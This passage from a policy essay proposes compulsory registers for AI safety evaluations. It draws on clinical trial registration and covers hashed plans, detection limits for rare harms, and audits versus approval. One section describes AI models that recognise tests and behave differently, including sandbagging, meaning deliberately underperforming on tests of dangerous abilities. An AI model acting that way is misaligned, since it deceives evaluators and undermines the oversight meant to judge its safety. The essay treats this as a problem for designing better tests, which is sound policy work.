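Most writers who favour compulsion would apply it to something other than a test plan. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests, for example that the testers had drawn out everything the model could do. Outside experts would review the defence, and development would stop if they found it inadequate. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls for mandatory disclosure of how dangerous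 a model is before the developer adds safeguards. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) comes closest in form, since it would require high-risk organisations to register their research plans with an authority. However, those plans would be used to catch forbidden research and would not be for safety tests. A compulsory register of safety tests would combine PREP-Eval's dated plan with the legal force that Barnett and Thiergart want, but none of these works proposes exactly that.

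### One test, from plan to result

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. On 1 March it registers a test using the details in the left-hand column.

| Entry in the register | Counterpart in a drug trial | Fault a reader could spot |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, without its safeguards | The drug and its formulation | Testing a weaker or better-protected version |
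| Search tools, five attempts per question, 50 hours of expert prompting | A full dose, for long enough to work | A half-hearted attempt to draw out abilities |
| Share of 200 laboratory questions answered correctly, in one official run | Primary outcome and number of participants | An easier measure, or a smaller test |
| Testers rephrase any question the model refuses | Rule for participants who drop out | Counting refusals as ignorance |
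| A score of 60% or more triggers stronger protection | Difference from placebo that would matter to patients | A threshold that has moved |
| Results due on release day or 1 June, whichever is earlier | Deadline for posting results | A late or missing report |

Suppose the model scores 64%, high enough to require the protection the developer promised in its registry entry. The developer posts the result, adds the protection and releases the model. If it had not registered a threshold beforehand, it could have set one at 70% after the test and reported that the model stayed below it. It can still argue for 70%, and it might be right, but readers will know that it changed its mind after seeing the score.

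A small or careless trial tends to hurt a drug company's case, because the company usually wants the trial to find an effect. But the same flaws help an AI developer, which wants its safety test to find nothing. A register of AI tests therefore has to record how rare a danger each test could have detected.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the arithmetic. Suppose testers send a model n harmful requests and get no harmful answers. They want to know whether the model's true rate of harmful answers is p or only half of p. The clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by:

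((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

With 520 requests and p at one in 100, the factor is about 0.07. If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to about 7%, which is useful evidence of safety. With p at one in 1,000, the factor is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 44%. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence about rare harms, which include the catastrophes that people worry about most. Kaur, who works at a company laboratory, wants developers to pre-register the kinds of harm they will test for, the rates they could detect and the criteria for their decision.

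### Sealing a plan with a hash

A developer may have good reasons not to publish its plan before the test. It can still prove later what the plan was by using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 for the common function SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) also requires that it be infeasible to work back from the string to the file or to find two files that share a string.

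1. The developer writes its plan and adds a long random number. Without the number, a rival could guess likely versions of the plan, hash each one and look for a match.
2. It sends the hash, but not the plan, to the register. A trusted time-stamping service signs the hash together with the date.
3. After the test, the developer publishes the plan and the random number.
4. Anyone can hash the published file. If the string matches the one in the register, the plan existed on that date and nobody has altered it since.

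Some researchers already do something like pre-registration. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked five test plans with SHA-256 hashes, which readers can recompute. A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged but not when it was written, so readers have to trust the date the researchers recorded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which concerns AI systems that score grant applications, adds a timestamp from an outside authority.

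A developer could cheat in two ways. It could run the test in secret, write a plan to suit the result and then seal the plan. It could also seal ten plans, each with a different threshold, and open only the one that the model passed. The second trick is easy to stop if the register shows how many plans each company has sealed and the law requires the company to open all of them by a deadline, at least to a regulator. Stopping the first requires some way of knowing when the test took place.

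### The case for a register

Carro and colleagues point out that a company testing its own model can report only the tests on which the model does well, or choose the most flattering method of analysis. They looked at recent model reports from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the developers had chosen the tests they reported, or whether they had run others. Registration would leave testers less room to favour their employer, though it would not make them independent.

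Choices about how to test a language model can change or even reverse the result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She ran the experiment in 2,430 versions, varying factors such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of extreme answers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have published any of these findings without falsifying any data. Anchoring isn't a safety risk, but a developer that tests for dangerous abilities has to make the same sorts of choices.

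Stelling and colleagues found that many developers define their thresholds loosely, which makes them easy to move. A company with a vague policy would have to turn it into a number before it could register a test, and this may be a register's most useful effect. The entry would also remain if the company never published the result, so outsiders could count unreported tests just as they now count unreported trials.

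Conflicted testers, shifting criteria and unseen failures all distorted the evidence on Paxil. Failed trials became easier to find once registration was compulsory, although researchers could not show that registration was the cause. Vaccaro cites research finding that pre-registered psychology studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, but careful researchers may simply be more willing to pre-register. There is no public proof that an AI developer has hidden a failed safety test. The case for a register therefore depends on developers' motives and opportunities to hide failures, and on what drug companies did when they had similar ones.

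### Cheap tests that leave no trace

A drug company can hardly run a large trial unnoticed, but an AI developer can repeat a test overnight. If a model would average 62% on the 200-question test above, just over the 60% threshold, it would score below 60% by luck in about one run in four, given fresh questions each time. A developer that ran the test ten times would have roughly a 95% chance of getting at least one reassuring score. It could then register the test, pretend to run it and report that score.

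Researchers have suggested several partial remedies. Vaccaro's template for pre-registration has a section on pilot tests, in which researchers state how many versions of the instructions they tried and on which models. This relies on honesty, but making a false statement in a legal filing is riskier for a developer than saying nothing. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which deals with AI systems that do research, goes further by counting every official test that anyone starts, even one that breaks down halfway, against a fixed allowance for error. If the whole allowance is 5% and the developer wants ten attempts, each attempt might get 0.5%, which is a much stricter standard.

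Software can enforce a plan too. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the researchers used a program that would not start an experiment unless the plan exactly matched the version they had committed. When one part of the experiment kept failing, they recorded it as missing data, as they had said they would before the final attempt. But they chose to use the program, and a developer could avoid it by copying the model to another computer.

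A better answer is to have someone other than the developer keep the questions. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam with public rules, in which developers must submit a fixed version of their model before the tasks are revealed. Developers could rehearse on similar questions but not on the real ones. A developer might refuse to hand a valuable model to an examiner, and the examiner might refuse to show the developer its questions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a way around this using encryption and restricted access. Evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a private safety benchmark without seeing the model's inner workings or showing the company the questions. This test covered only one small model, but it shows that the method works outside the laboratory.

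### Models that change before release

A phase 3 trial normally tests the same tablets that patients will later buy. But an AI developer may keep training a model after its safety tests or change the filters around it, and may update the model again a month after release, so a registered result could soon describe a version that nobody uses.

The developer can at least identify what it tested. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the exact model version and any active safeguards. *Attestable Audits* describes running a test inside a protected part of a processor, which issues a signed record linking the hashes of the inputs and outputs. If the inputs include the model, a regulator can check whether the model on sale has the same hash. A mismatch would show that the old result might no longer apply, but it would not prove that the product was more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings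 to carry conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold, and a register could treat old results the same way.

Evaluators can also register a plan before a model is released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried out its method on 14 existing models and then registered it on 25 March 2026. The plan committed the team to testing later models from four companies, and they eventually tested six models. They could not have seen the results in advance, because those models had not been released when they registered the plan. A developer has its own models months before the public does, so it would have to register before training finished to offer the same assurance.

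### Dangers that no plan foresaw

Some of the most valuable safety work is unplanned. In red-teaming, testers try whatever they can think of to make a model misbehave, and follow up anything odd. Brundage and colleagues call loosely structured red-teaming essential for finding new weaknesses. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can ever list every threat in advance, particularly if a model can find routes to harm that no human has considered. A strict register could push staff to run a fixed list of tests instead of exploring in this way.

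Registration doesn't have to forbid exploration. Carro and colleagues would let evaluators depart from a plan as long as they explain why, and they accept that their protocol does not suit purely exploratory work. Similarly, the sponsor of a medical trial names its primary outcome in advance but must also report serious adverse events that nobody expected. An AI developer could register the tests it will use to support a safety claim and also report any serious danger it finds by other means.

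Developers could evade the requirement by relabelling a test with bad results as exploratory. A rule could close most of this loophole by requiring them to report dangers found in any test, whatever its label, and by barring them from citing unregistered tests as evidence that a model is safe. Someone would still have to judge which findings are serious enough to report.

### Keeping dangerous details out of the register

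Publishing the plan for an AI safety evaluation in advance can create two problems that clinical trial registers seldom have. A full plan for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help somebody build such a weapon. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because they may end up in the training data of later models.

Public bodies and researchers broadly agree that different readers should get different amounts of detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which needs to know about weaknesses to fix them. For sensitive tests, evaluators would tell the public how they had made and checked the questions, perhaps with harmless examples. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the withheld details to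 an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the model report.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose limiting the claims researchers can make according to how much evidence they disclose. Researchers who publish their evidence could make full-strength claims. Those who show it only to a confidential panel could make strong but qualified claims. Those who show it to nobody could mention the result as background, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. This would remove much of the incentive to call everything secret.

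In the biological example, the public entry could list the model version, the type of threat, the 60% threshold and the reporting date, with a hash of the rest. A regulator would hold the questions and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. An attacker would learn very little from the threshold, but the public could also learn little from it alone about whether the test was hard, so somebody competent has to read the sealed part.

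Under this arrangement, the public would see that a test existed and whether the model had passed, but would still have to trust the regulator about the test's quality. That would be an improvement on the situation with antidepressants, in which the FDA knew about the failed trials and doctors did not, though critics could say it recreates the same problem.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pill, an AI model may behave better because it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model might give safe answers only while it detects a test, or deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Asking more questions would not help much. Kaur notes that if a model adopts one strategy as soon as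 it recognises the test, a thousand answers may reveal little more than that strategy.

If developers publish their evaluation plans, future models might learn from the register what tests look like, which could make it easier for them to recognise when they are being tested. Sealing the plans and keeping the test questions private reduces that risk. A developer could also register how it will look for signs that a model recognised the test, and what it will conclude if it finds them. Otherwise it could dismiss those signs when a result is reassuring but use them to explain away an alarming one.

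Registration cannot solve the problem of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A developer could follow an honest plan exactly and still wrongly conclude that its model is safe. Registration guards against testers who mislead others or themselves, but detecting sandbagging requires better tests.

### Who could refuse an unregistered test?

In medicine, ethics committees can block a trial and journal editors can refuse to publish its results, but an AI developer can test its own software and publish the results without approval from either.

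Vishwarupe and colleagues want the machine-learning conference NeurIPS to act as a gatekeeper for papers that claim a leading model is safe. NeurIPS has changed researchers' habits before, with a reproducibility checklist that other conferences copied. The threat of rejection would influence scientists who need publications, but a company could move the claim from the paper to its model report. Brundage and colleagues expect customers, investors and insurers to press companies to accept audits before any law exists. These groups could also ask for registration, but only if they were willing to turn down a popular model.

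A law could make registration a condition of release. This might be easier to enforce than the American rules on trials, because major model launches are public. An official could compare them with the register in an afternoon and find any model without an entry for each required risk. Officials would also have to punish violations, which the FDA has hardly ever done.

A check that relies on public launches would miss models that a company uses only internally. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before they start to train a leading model. Officials would then know about these models before any public launch and could ask for a registered evaluation plan for each one.

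### Would developers test less?

A developer that must publish whatever it finds may choose not to test, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts when testing is optional. Registration also takes work. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may need more resources than other approaches and is a poor fit for very short timelines. McCaslin and colleagues say that teams write model reports under intense commercial time pressure. Such teams might register easy tests and skip harder ones.

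A duty to test, like the one on drug companies, would stop a developer from avoiding bad news by leaving a risk untested. The European code already imposes such a duty on the companies that sign it. But a developer could still choose an easy test, and a regulator may not know enough to set a good minimum standard. Registration could help, because officials could compare the tests that different companies had planned for the same risk and ask the company with the least demanding test to justify it.

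A law could limit the burden by requiring registration only for tests that a developer relies on when it decides to release a model. Engineers run many routine checks during training, and registering all of them would make the important entries hard to find.

### Registers, audits and approval

A register is the weakest of three ways to check a developer's safety claims. An outside auditor can inspect the developer's records and repeat its tests. Under an approval system like the FDA's, a regulator would examine the evidence before release and could refuse approval. The table shows which faults each method would probably catch if officials enforced the rules.

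| Fault | Register | Outside audit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer drops a registered test after a bad result | Yes | Yes, with access to records | Yes, though the public may not hear of it |
| Developer moves the threshold afterwards | Yes | Yes, if the auditor has the original | Yes |
| Developer repeats a test in private | No | Perhaps, from computer logs | Only with inspections |
| Testers make little effort to draw out abilities | Partly, from the plan | Yes, by repeating the test | Yes, by demanding a better one |
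| Released model differs from the tested one | Only if someone compares versions | Yes | Yes, if changes need fresh approval |
| Developer reports a danger and releases the model anyway | Public learns of it | Public may learn of it | Regulator can refuse |
| Nobody has thought of the danger | No | Perhaps, by exploring | Probably not |

Auditors have the advantage of access, but even a good one might currently miss a developer's private repeats of an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Companies could also look for a lenient auditor, so Brundage and colleagues propose a public body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

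Audits and registers would work better together. An auditor with a dated plan can compare it with the company's logs and look for tests that never reached the register. Without a dated plan, the auditor has to rely on the company's account of what it had planned to test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope of their work partway through, because serious problems may not appear until then. A registered plan would let readers see what the auditor had changed.

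Unless developers need approval to proceed, they could publish a frightening result and go ahead regardless. Some proposals move towards requiring approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that governments might eventually require a structured argument that a training run is safe, as they do for nuclear power stations, including plans for testing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) would make approval in China's existing registry of generative AI depend partly on passing tests for dangerous abilities.

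Approval is also the hardest system for a regulator to run. The FDA can judge a drug against a primary outcome such as a depression score, but researchers still disagree about what most AI safety tests measure. If an agency approved a model based on a poor test, it would give people false confidence. Requiring new approval for every update could delay repairs to a model's safeguards. Even with an approval system, the public might not learn of unfavourable results, because the regulator might not publish them.
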